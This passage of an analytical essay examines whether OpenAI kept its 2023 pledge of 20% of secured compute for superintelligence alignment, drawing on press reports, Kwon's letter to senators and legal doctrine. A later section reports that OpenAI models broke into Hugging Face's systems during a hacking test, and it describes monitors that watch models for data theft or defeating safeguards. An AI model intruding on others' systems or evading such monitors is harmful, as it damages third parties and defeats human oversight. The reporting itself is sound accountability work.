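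John Schulman, another co-founder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to a Wired report cited by Gizmodo (2024). He had left by late August. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) listed him among departures that also included Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, three researchers who had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on the safety of highly capable future AI and that only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described them as "individually giving up".

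Kokotajlo's count covers more than the Superalignment team, and he wasn't describing its compute. But he also said that some former members of the team had moved to other teams where OpenAI let them work on similar projects. This point in OpenAI's favour carries some weight because he was otherwise so critical of the company. Compute for superintelligence alignment therefore didn't necessarily fall to zero in May 2024, but it became much harder to trace because it was now part of the budgets of teams that also did other things.

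### How far to trust the witnesses

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both. The fear for jobs suggests that some of them still worked at OpenAI, so the account did not come only from people who had left in anger.

The fear of losing equity came from OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they broke it, and they would lose the equity if they refused to sign. Equity often made up most of an employee's pay, so this was a powerful reason to keep quiet. Vox reported the terms that May, after Kokotajlo refused to sign. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed",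 that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's equity, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

Because of these agreements, the silence of other former members is weak evidence that they were content. They could lose a great deal of money by saying publicly that OpenAI had broken the pledge, but could safely say that the team had received its share. None of the former members quoted in these reports said that it had. This is also weak evidence, because satisfied people rarely seek out reporters.

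Aschenbrenner was unusual in being free to talk. OpenAI fired him just before his first equity was due to vest and, he told Patel, still offered him close to a million dollars' worth if he signed. He turned it down, so he is unlikely to have been speaking for money, though he still had a grievance, having recently lost his job.

Leike and Sutskever had competing interests, since Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and Sutskever founded a competitor. The head of any research team is also likely to think that it deserves more resources. But admitting that the team was short of compute reflected badly on the assurances Leike had given recruits.

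The reports may rest on fewer independent witnesses than their number suggests. Leike or Aschenbrenner could be among Kahn's half a dozen sources, and some of the same people could have talked to the New Yorker. Aschenbrenner mentioned earlier reporting when he brought up the commitment, so he may have been partly repeating what he had read. Members of a small team would also have discussed their compute with one another, and one person's estimate could easily have become everybody's. But Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the shortage began, so they had evidently not agreed on a common story.

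These accounts are most credible on what people experienced directly. A researcher remembers asking for GPUs and being refused, and several people describe this happening repeatedly. The percentages are less certain because they depend on a company-wide total that few employees are likely to have seen. OpenAI has not released its internal records of quarterly budgets and flex requests, which would presumably show how many GPUs the team had, what kind they were, and how long the team had them.

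## How OpenAI answered

After Leike complained in May 2024 that his team had been short of compute, OpenAI did not publicly address the 20% pledge for more than two months. It then told five US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was keeping it, but gave no figures.

### The first replies

Altman first gave Leike a short, friendly reply and promised a longer post. Newsday quoted him as saying he was "super appreciative" of Leike's contributions and agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

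Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement on Saturday 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) presented it as a response to Leike's criticism, and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduced it in full. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of advanced AI, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and would have to do more with each new model. They pointed to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities before a release. They expected future models to take actions in the world, and said making those models safe would require "an enormous amount of foundational work". One of their examples was scalable oversight, which had been central to the Superalignment team's research. They also said they were willing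 to delay releases if a model was not safe enough.

Altman and Brockman did not mention the 20%, compute or the Superalignment team. The closest they came was a promise to "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales", which commits OpenAI to some long-term research but not to any particular amount. This omission is easier to excuse than the later ones, because Leike had not mentioned the 20% either and Fortune's report did not come out until three days later. But Leike had written that his researchers were struggling for compute, and Altman and Brockman could have said how much the team had been getting.

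OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article in Fortune, which appeared on 21 May. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and AI companies. The update did not mention the pledge, and OpenAI had probably prepared it for the summit rather than as an answer to Fortune. But it contains an early form of the defence OpenAI used that summer, stating that safety work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that the company's investment in that work would only increase.

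The update lists ten practices, which suggest what OpenAI might count as safety work across the company. They include testing models before release, monitoring for abuse, protecting children, guarding against election disinformation and studying how AI might affect jobs. Under research, OpenAI named practical alignment, safety systems, the later stages of training and resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. It did not name superintelligence alignment as a separate research area, though it said in the introduction that its safety work extended to "far more capable systems".

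Several of these practices, including those on abuse, disinformation and jobs, cover problems that OpenAI had kept separate from the new team's work in July 2023. Some also use compute for work that has little to do with research. For example, OpenAI said in the update that it used GPT-4 to help moderate content. This takes more compute as the amount of content grows, even if nobody learns anything new about aligning AI.

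### The senators' questions and Kwon's letter

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other U.S. senators sent Altman twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its public commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it had taken or would take, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating to AI safety research. They asked for answers by 13 August but could not compel OpenAI to give them.

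The senators cited OpenAI's announcement in a footnote but misdescribed the pledge. They left out the words "secured to date", so they appeared to be asking about a fifth of everything OpenAI had. They also wrote "AI safety" instead of the announcement's "superintelligence alignment", a much narrower subject. They asked for a percentage only if OpenAI was not going to honour the pledge, so OpenAI could fully answer the question by saying yes, without giving a number.

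According to The Decoder, OpenAI soon posted several statements on X, possibly in response, that covered its new Safety and Security Committee among other subjects. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the formal reply on 31 July.

Kwon wrote that in July 2023 OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent" of the computing resources it "had secured", over a "multi-year period". He said OpenAI had always meant this to cover "safety efforts happening across our company", rather than the work of "a specific team", and that it continued to uphold the commitment.

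That was a yes to the senators' main question, but Kwon did not describe the steps OpenAI was taking, which they had also asked about. He did not say how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much of it had gone to safety since then, or how much OpenAI planned to provide in each remaining year. He also did not name the teams that shared the compute or explain what counted as a safety effort.

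Without a schedule, the senators had no way of telling what he meant by upholding the commitment. He may have meant that safety work had received 20% of the 2023 compute during the first year, that OpenAI had delivered a smaller amount and was on course to provide the rest, or only that the company still intended to provide it by the end of the period. The last could have been true even if OpenAI had so far delivered almost nothing.

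Kwon also did not confirm or deny press reports that the Superalignment team had gone short of GPUs. If the compute was for the whole company, the team could have received 1% while other teams used the rest, so his account and the reports can both be true. Resolving the dispute would then require knowing what those other teams were doing, which he did not say.

Kwon could have given a percentage without revealing OpenAI's total compute. He could have written that safety work had used, say, 12% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI had a plausible reason to keep the total private, since rivals could use it to estimate how large a model OpenAI could train.

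He was more specific on other subjects. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, he promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. He also told the senators that the Safety and Security Committee was reviewing OpenAI's processes.

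Kwon was, however, as evasive about employees' shares as he was about compute. The senators had asked whether OpenAI would give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers, which let employees of a private company sell their shares. He replied that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That is reassuring, but it doesn't answer the question, because employees could keep their shares and still be unable to sell them.

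Altman posted an update on X the next day, 1 August, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next* (2024). He began with the pledge, writing "As we said last july" and that OpenAI would give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. He did not say how OpenAI was doing this. He also said OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate AI models, early access to its next model. The senators had asked whether government agencies could test that model before its release.

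### What changed in the wording

Kwon and Altman both presented their versions as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but each differs from the original.

| Version | Share | Of what | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening summary, July 2023 | 20% | Compute "secured to date" | "This effort", just after a mention of the new team | None given |
| Announcement, fuller version, July 2023 | 20% | Compute "secured to date" | Solving superintelligence alignment | Four years |
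| Senators' question, 22 July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | None given |
| Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety, across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

The most important change is in the purpose of the compute. Kwon denied that it was only for one team, and the 2023 announcement supports him, since it mentions "many teams". But those teams were supposed to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which Kwon replaced with AI safety in general without acknowledging the change. The senators had made this easier by using the broader term themselves.

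They had asked about research, but he answered about "safety efforts", a broader term that could include running filters and checking accounts for abuse. He began by saying the pledge was meant to further OpenAI's "safety research agenda", so he may not have intended the difference. Bloomberg took him to mean "safety-related research".

Kwon described the baseline more accurately than the senators had. He wrote that OpenAI pledged a share of the resources it "had secured", a limit the senators had left out. But the wording was easy to miss, and Bloomberg's reporters, writing about the letter itself, still described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources". On Friar's figures, a fifth of the company's compute at the end of 2024 was already about three times a fifth of its 2023 supply. Kwon could have prevented the misreading with one more sentence saying that the pledge did not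 grow with the company.

Kwon also described the period more vaguely. The four years in the announcement end in July 2027, after which people can ask whether OpenAI delivered the full amount. A "multi-year period" has no end date, so if OpenAI had delivered only part of the compute by then, it could say that the period was not over. Kwon may have meant the same four years, but he had no obvious reason to leave the number out.

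The new words "at least" slightly strengthen the promise by making 20% a minimum. They mean less than they could because OpenAI never said how much compute 20% was.

Altman's version is the loosest and, taken literally, the most generous. He didn't limit the pledge to compute secured by 2023, so his words suggest a fifth of everything OpenAI had or would have. He almost certainly didn't mean to enlarge the pledge that much in a casual post, and his reference to the previous July implied that nothing had changed. Leike had been just as loose in 2023, when he wrote in a tweet quoted by AIwire that "20% of compute is not a small amount". People who knew the details often left them out, so the omission doesn't prove that Altman was trying to mislead anyone.

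The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. It added that Leike had accused the company of breaking the pledge, although in his public thread he had complained of a compute shortage without mentioning the 20%. By August 2024, readers could easily have believed that OpenAI had promised more than it did and that Leike had directly accused it of breaking that promise.

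### Stein-Perlman's criticism and correction

Within days, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' work on safety, published a detailed criticism of Kwon's letter. At first he called its account of the 20% "straightforward gaslighting". He pointed out that OpenAI had made the pledge in the same sentence that introduced the team, in an announcement called *Introducing Superalignment*. As far as he knew, everyone had understood the compute to be for Superalignment, including people at or close to OpenAI. He acknowledged that he had not found a really explicit statement from OpenAI's leaders saying so.

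Stein-Perlman later added a correction, based on the fuller version of the pledge, saying that the commitment was to superintelligence alignment and not to the Superalignment team. This removed much of the basis for the charge of gaslighting, because Kwon's remark about "a specific team" fairly described the original text. His remaining objection was narrower but is harder to answer. He did not think the pledge covered the post-training team, which refines models before release, or the near-term work of the safety systems and preparedness teams. Kwon's wording would let OpenAI count all of them toward the pledge.

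Stein-Perlman also accepted that OpenAI might not have broken the literal promise, because it did not require the company to provide any of the compute before 2027. He still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by denying the team compute and giving it no plan for when the compute would come. The lack of a plan is the stronger complaint, because a company that meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year could have told its researchers, and they could have designed their early experiments around a small budget. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the researchers the schedule.

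In his correction, Stein-Perlman also claimed that OpenAI's reason for withholding the compute was not that other safety work needed it. If true, this would badly weaken Kwon's account, but Stein-Perlman gave no evidence, and confirming it would require knowing how OpenAI divided its GPUs among all its teams.

His criticism of the letter's vagueness was better supported. He called Kwon's sentence close to the most misleading way possible to say that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023 and was not due until 2027. This is a little unfair to Kwon, who did include the word "secured", which the senators had left out. But OpenAI was better placed than anyone to correct the misreading. It had written the original announcement, had seen people misread it for a year, and had now received a letter from five senators who misread it in the same way.

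The vagueness of Kwon's letter is weak evidence either way about whether OpenAI was hiding a bad number. The letter was also vague about tender offers, which puzzled Stein-Perlman because he thought it was in OpenAI's interest to say clearly that it would not exclude its critics. So Kwon may simply have been writing the way companies usually write to politicians.

### The case for integrating the researchers

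OpenAI had a better argument for breaking up the team than for its account of the pledge. About two weeks after the resignations, The Information reported that several AI safety experts saw some sense in moving the researchers into other groups. They thought separating the team from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a problem all along, partly because it "can create an us-versus-them dynamic".

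A separate safety team has to ask other people for early versions of a model, changes to its training, and GPUs, and each request slows down somebody else's project. Researchers who help train a model can try out alignment methods as they go and find out sooner which ones fail. The Superalignment team would have needed this kind of cooperation eventually, because Leike expected other groups to take over its methods once the methods were ready to scale up. OpenAI's practical alignment work had already spread to other teams this way.

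The Information also gave reasons for scepticism. The new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman, and he sat on the Safety and Security Committee, which was to advise the board on safety. The committee's four members, including Altman, were all directors, so half of the eight-person board would be advising the full board. Another danger is that researchers who join a team with a product to release will spend their time on that product. Aschenbrenner had said the 20% commitment was meant to guard against this.

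Even if OpenAI was right to integrate the researchers, that doesn't show whether it was providing the compute, because where people work and how much computing they get are separate decisions. OpenAI could have moved everyone to new teams and still reserved a compute budget for superintelligence alignment that any team could use for suitable experiments. This would have fitted the 2023 wording better than a budget for a single team.

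### After August 2024

OpenAI appears to have said nothing new publicly about the 20% in 2025 or 2026, including when the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the Superalignment team had received only 1% to 2%. Kwon's earlier answer does not settle much, since it could be true even if the team received very little.

One possible exception comes from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published policies. Its *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record dated 12 May 2026, quotes an OpenAI page on safety standards as stating that the company had set up a Superalignment team, "committing 20% of our compute to solving it". If the page was still online then, OpenAI was advertising a team it had dissolved two years earlier, and leaving out that the pledge covered only compute already secured. The record doesn't show when OpenAI wrote the passage, because ConductAtlas gives the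 same date for the page's last update as for the start of its own tracking. But the passage reads like something written before May 2024, so it is more likely to be old text that nobody had corrected than a new promise.

OpenAI used a 20% figure again in August 2026, this time for the compute needed to monitor its models. It had paused some of its training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new system in which automated monitors watch its most capable models for attempts to steal data or defeat safeguards. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity being watched. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that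 OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it was monitoring, so outsiders cannot work out what share of that total the monitoring uses.

In the same post, OpenAI promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but it didn't give an amount or mention the 2023 pledge. OpenAI also said that many experiments with Astra, its most capable model, could not resume until it moved them to more secure systems, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first.

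## Whether the pledge was kept under each reading

OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge, while people who knew the Superalignment team's work say the team never got its share. Both can be right because they interpret the pledge differently. The table is based on a supply of 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and an assumed tripling each year. OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten and a half months, when roughly seven-eighths of any first-year amount was due.

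| Reading | Due by mid-May 2024 | Due by July 2027 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all OpenAI's compute as it grows, for the Superalignment team | At least 17.5 units | About 800 units | The team reportedly got 1 to 3.5 units, then ceased to exist | Broken |
| 20% of the 2023 supply every year, for the team | 17.5 | 80 | The same | Broken |
| 20% of the 2023 supply every year, for superintelligence alignment by any team | 17.5 | 80 | The same, and no sign that other teams made up the difference | Probably broken |
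| 5% of the 2023 supply every year, for superintelligence alignment by any team | 4.4 | 20 | The team's reported share falls short, but other teams' use is unknown | Impossible to tell |
| A fixed total for superintelligence alignment, with no yearly minimum | 0 to 2 | 20 or 80 | OpenAI has published nothing about deliveries | Not yet due |
| Safety work across the company | 0 to 17.5 | 20 to 80 | OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge but gives no figures | Impossible to tell |

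The first two verdicts don't depend on anonymous sources. OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years of the pledge left, so the team could not have received a four-year share even if OpenAI had granted every request until then. But these are also the least plausible readings of what OpenAI promised. The first leaves out the words "secured to date", and Leike said in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily for his team.

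The third reading is the most natural one, and OpenAI probably failed to meet it. Meeting it by May 2024 would have required other teams to spend 14 to 17 units on superintelligence alignment, at least four times as much as the dedicated team spent. Leike expected other teams to use a lot of compute once a method was ready to scale up, but no method was. A large project could have gone unnoticed, but OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it when Leike complained.

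### Converting between baselines

The estimate of 1 to 3.5 units comes from the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%. Tech Brew's summary doesn't make clear whether that is a share of OpenAI's July 2023 compute or of the compute it had when the figure was calculated.

A share *s* of OpenAI's current compute equals *s* × *g* of its July 2023 compute, where *g* is the factor by which its compute has grown since then. For 1% to 2% of current compute to match 20% of its July 2023 compute, OpenAI's compute must have grown 10 to 20 times. To match 5%, it need only have grown 2.5 to 5 times.

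Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast its compute grew in late 2023. But if it tripled or quadrupled yearly from the day of the announcement, in line with estimates for later years, it would have reached the necessary growth on these dates.

| Share of current compute | Share of 2023 supply to match | Growth needed | Date if compute triples yearly | Date if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2.5 times | May 2024 | March 2024 |
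| 1% | 5% | 5 times | December 2024 | September 2024 |
| 2% | 20% | 10 times | August 2025 | March 2025 |
| 1% | 20% | 20 times | March 2026 | September 2025 |

The team was gone by mid-May 2024, so only the first row falls within its lifetime, and only at the end. OpenAI's supply would have been lower on average over the whole period, at 1.7 times its July 2023 level if it was tripling yearly, or 1.9 times if it was quadrupling. A steady 2% of current compute would then have equaled 3.4% to 3.9% of the 2023 supply, and a steady 1% about half that. At 2%, the team would have received at most 3.4 units over ten and a half months, compared with the 4.4 due at 5% a year.

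Even that may be too generous, because the calculation counts only running machines, while Leike's baseline also included machines on order. Orders can be far larger than the running fleet. Friar put OpenAI's capacity at about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, the company announced in the spring of 2026 that it had reached 10 gigawatts in the United States alone, including 3 contracted in the previous 90 days. Orders in 2023 were presumably smaller. But if OpenAI had twice as much compute on order in July 2023 as it had running, its running supply would have only just reached the baseline by the time the team ended. Then *g* would be about 1, and 2% of current compute would be about 2% of the baseline.

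The New Yorker's percentage might also be a share of research compute alone. If OpenAI used half of its compute to serve customers and half for research, 2% of its research compute would be 1% of the total.

This uncertainty matters much less than the schedule does. Under either baseline, 1% to 2% was a small fraction of what was due if OpenAI owed 20% of the 2023 supply every year, and it was enough if OpenAI owed almost nothing until the fourth year. The choice of baseline makes a real difference only if OpenAI owed 5% a year. In that case, the team got as little as a fifth of its due on one baseline and about three-quarters on the other.

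### What counts as safety compute

Kwon told the senators that the pledge covered safety efforts across the company. No agreed rule determines which efforts count as safety, and Altman has used the term loosely. Tech Brew reports that he told the New Yorker OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much the alignment share depends on which work is counted. It assumes that superintelligence alignment research uses 2 units of compute a year while the company's total grows from 100 units in the pledge's first year to 2,700 in its fourth. Half of the total runs products, and filters take a tenth of that half. Training on human feedback takes 2% of the total, and testing before release takes 1%. In the fourth year, AI monitors also watch a tenth of everything OpenAI runs, using a fifth as much compute as the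 activity they watch.

| What OpenAI counts | Total in the first year | Total in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence alignment research only | 2 units | 2 units |
| Plus training on human feedback | 4 | 56 |
| Plus testing before release | 5 | 83 |
| Plus filters on live products | 10 | 218 |
| Plus monitoring of models | 10 | 272 |

With these numbers, the broadest count covers only half of the 20 units due in the first year under the strictest fixed schedule. By the fourth year, the first three kinds of work alone pass 80 units, the amount due over all four years, even though research on superintelligence has not increased. Different assumptions would change the first column a lot, but not easily the pattern. Most safety work grows with the products and models it protects, while the pledge is fixed to the 2023 supply, so OpenAI will keep the pledge just by growing if it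 counts broadly enough.

One reasonable way to decide which work counts toward the pledge is to exclude anything that a company that never expected to build superintelligence would do anyway. Such a company would certainly train its chatbot on human feedback, because the chatbot would be much less useful without it. This training can fairly be called alignment, but OpenAI's announcement kept it separate from the new effort. Testing before release is harder to classify. Checking whether a model swears at customers would not count, but checking whether it deceives its developers is close to what the Superalignment team had planned.

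Filters fail the test most clearly, and they are one of the few kinds of safety work for which OpenAI has published a compute figure. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first select content for Safety Reasoner to review. For images and for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time.

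OpenAI wrote that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That is close to 20%, but it is a maximum for particular launches, and "total compute" presumably means the compute for the launch. OpenAI also said that it often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns about the risks, so the share may fall after the first weeks. The figure does not directly measure the share for the company as a whole.

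The other published figure is the 20% overhead from August 2026 for monitoring OpenAI's most capable models. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* notes that this is not 20% of OpenAI's GPUs, budget or researchers, and that the overhead depends heavily on the workload. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would use only a sixth of the combined compute, because it adds 20 units to every 100 units of monitored activity.

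According to Xataka, detectors, which use little compute, examine a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to specialised AI agents, which analyse it and decide what to do. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during reinforcement learning and during evaluations in which they can use tools. It also requires the monitoring whenever anyone runs Astra.

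Monitoring has a better claim than filters to count toward the pledge, because having one AI check another is the basic idea of scalable oversight. A company worried only about rude or inaccurate chatbots would not look inside a model for signs that it was cheating. But running a monitor a billion times is mostly an operational use of compute, and the amount grows as tool use increases, whether or not anyone learns how to align a more capable system. According to Xataka, OpenAI lists monitoring and alignment as separate lines of defence. It would be fair to count the compute used to develop and test the monitors, but much less fair to count all the compute they use afterwards.

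OpenAI could also count other kinds of safety work toward the 20%. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes its safeguards from research to public release, including isolated environments for models under development, alignment tests, close monitoring inside the company and protection against misuse. OpenAI could easily present all of these as one safety budget.

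The best recent evidence of more alignment research is a count of working time. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that documented workweeks on "Safety and Alignment" rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase came from new hires and from existing researchers who changed their focus, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. More researchers usually need more GPUs, but the number depends on the work, from almost none for writing policies to possibly thousands for training deceptive models for a stress test.

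Those researchers also use compute by handing tasks to coding agents, which hardly anyone did in 2023. According to the same OpenAI update, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At those rates, a hundred alignment researchers would use between $60 million and $575 million worth over 250 working days, or about 0.1% to a little over 1% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026. Even a narrow count should include this compute, because OpenAI's original plan was to have AI do alignment research.

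### The July 2027 end date

OpenAI's strongest defence, which it has not clearly made, is that the total does not fall due until July 2027. The announcement set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI cannot yet have failed to deliver that total, and providing most of the compute late in the period would fit the research plan.

OpenAI could also still keep the literal promise easily, even if it delivered nothing before 2027. On Friar's figures, a fifth of the 2023 supply is 40 megawatts, which over four years comes to 160 megawatt-years. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply that in about a month. It could supply the smaller total, based on 5% a year, in about eight days, and more efficient chips would shorten both times.

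OpenAI also wouldn't have to give up its other research. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that long-term, foundational research accounts for the majority of the company's compute. If that is true, 40 megawatts is at most about 4% of what such research already gets. Chen was answering ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to ChatGPT, so he had a reason to present research's share as large. Still, given his figure, it is hard to argue that the company can't spare the compute.

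But the people who were going to use the compute have left. OpenAI pledged it to a problem, so dissolving one team did not cancel the promise. Still, the amount mattered because the team had a plan for it. If OpenAI gave the early experiments too little compute, a large delivery in 2027 would lead to less progress than it would have after three years of properly resourced experiments. It would also come too late to help meet the original four-year goal.

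It is unclear how much of the necessary expertise OpenAI still has. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. That reply is weak evidence about what OpenAI's researchers work on, and the rise in alignment work later in 2026 suggests the company does have people working on safety. OpenAI may well have enough people to use the compute now, but they would be starting several years late and without most of the researchers who joined because of the pledge.

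The automated researcher is also late. Leike hoped to have mostly built it by the summer of 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and set a target of March 2028 for a full automated researcher, eight months after the pledge ends. The plan's heaviest use of compute, which is the best justification for spending it late, would therefore come after OpenAI's obligation had ended.

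The intern weakens this objection somewhat. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and its agents can already do part of the job. By October they were completing an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If OpenAI wanted to put a lot of compute into alignment in the pledge's last year, it could usefully run these agents, which Leike did not have in 2023.

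Whether the compute will come is uncertain. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI's researchers still apply to top executives for computing credits, and that in the months before February 2026 people outside the language-model teams often got nothing or too little to test their ideas. This suggests that hostility to safety work was not the only reason OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests, and that long-term research still had to compete for GPUs case by case. Alignment researchers mostly study language models, so they may get more compute than the people who complained.

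### The records that would settle it

Under the two readings in which the compute was meant for the Superalignment team, OpenAI's own announcement that the team had ended is enough to show that the pledge was not kept. The team's quarterly budgets would show only how far short of the pledged compute it was on the day it ended.

If the pledge covered superintelligence alignment by any team, two documents would be enough to show whether OpenAI kept it: a list of the compute it had running and on order on 5 July 2023, and a record of its compute use since then, broken down by project and not just by team. The 5% reading needs the same documents in more detail, including the type of chip and the hours each project had it, because the reported shortfall under that reading is small enough that old hardware or a few projects elsewhere could change the verdict.

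If the pledge was for a fixed total with no yearly minimum, only a final count in July 2027 can show whether OpenAI kept it. Before then, a dated plan showing when OpenAI meant to provide the compute would be good evidence that it really intended to do so late in the period. The plan would be far more convincing if OpenAI wrote it before the complaints became public in May 2024.

The company-wide reading is the hardest to settle. A single percentage, such as the senators requested in the *Letter to OpenAI* published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, would not be enough, because a company could reach 20% with filters alone. OpenAI would have to report how much compute it used for each kind of safety work, and how much it was already using for each in July 2023, so that readers could exclude any work they thought did not count and see how much was new.

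## Why nobody could compel OpenAI to deliver

OpenAI controls both the compute and the records that would show whether it kept the pledge. Anyone trying to obtain either would have needed authority inside the company or a legal claim against it. The people who cared most about the pledge had little authority or legal claim, and those with power over OpenAI were mostly concerned with other things.

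### Who controlled the GPUs

Sutskever and Leike wrote the announcement, but OpenAI's senior executives allowed the company to make the promise and also decided each quarter how to divide its GPUs. Kahn names McGrew and Murati among those who turned down the team's requests. Nobody has described a way for the team to appeal, or anyone outside that group of executives who was responsible for making sure the team got the 20%.

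A promise like this becomes less attractive to a company once it has been made. OpenAI got the recruits and the good publicity in the first few months, but it had four years to provide the compute. An executive with spare GPUs could give them to alignment research that might produce results in 2027, to a larger model that competitors were also trying to build, or to ChatGPT, whose users were already waiting. In November 2023, Altman paused new sign-ups for the paid version of ChatGPT because OpenAI lacked the capacity to serve more people. The pledge set no schedule, so it was easy to defend giving the GPUs to ChatGPT for one more quarter.

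The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had the most formal power. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The directors could therefore have asked for the compute figures and told Altman to deliver. But they depended on him for information. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified that "we did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News. She was talking about oversight in general, but a board in that position would have had trouble checking whether the compute pledge was being kept.

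The board then used its strongest power and fired Altman, but the staff rebelled and he was back within a week. McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Any later director who wanted to fight Altman over the alignment budget knew that the board had tried to remove him and failed.

That left the researchers with the option of resigning. A member of the team, whose account OODA Loop summarised, said the refused requests for compute helped push several people to leave in May 2024. The staff rebellion had worked because OpenAI could not run without most of its employees, but losing 25 alignment researchers would not stop the company. Each resignation also left fewer people asking for GPUs.

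Leike's resignation hurt OpenAI's reputation but didn't get his team the compute. His words have since been used in litigation over other harms. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, brought on behalf of a ChatGPT user and published by Tech Justice Law (2026), quotes his line about "shiny products" as evidence that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous.

### What the team and its recruits could claim

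A contract requires a reasonably definite promise to an identifiable party, who gives something in return. American courts usually treat a public announcement as a statement of intent, unless it is so specific that a reader can accept it by taking the action it describes. OpenAI made its pledge to the public and dedicated the compute to a research problem, so there was no specific recipient who could sue to enforce it.

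A recruit would have a better argument than a member of the public, because he could say that OpenAI offered him the use of this compute and that he gave up another job in return. His case would be stronger if his offer letter contained the promise, but no such letter has become public. Offer letters also commonly state that they replace anything the employer said earlier. Even if a court found a contract, it would have to decide how much OpenAI owed and when, and the plausible answers differ by a factor of forty. It would then probably award money, since courts rarely order an employer to give an employee particular equipment.

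People who relied on a promise without having a contract usually fall back on promissory estoppel. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, sets out the test. The promisor must have had reason to expect that people would act on the promise, somebody must have acted on it, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. California courts also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous.

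The recruits could easily meet part of this test, because OpenAI used the pledge to attract them. But the lack of a schedule would again be a problem, and a loss would be hard to prove. OpenAI's valuation rose from roughly $17 billion to more than $850 billion in under four years, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). A researcher who joined in 2023 and stayed long enough to earn equity probably did very well financially, even if the work was disappointing. Someone who turned down a better offer to join OpenAI and left before earning any equity would have a stronger case.

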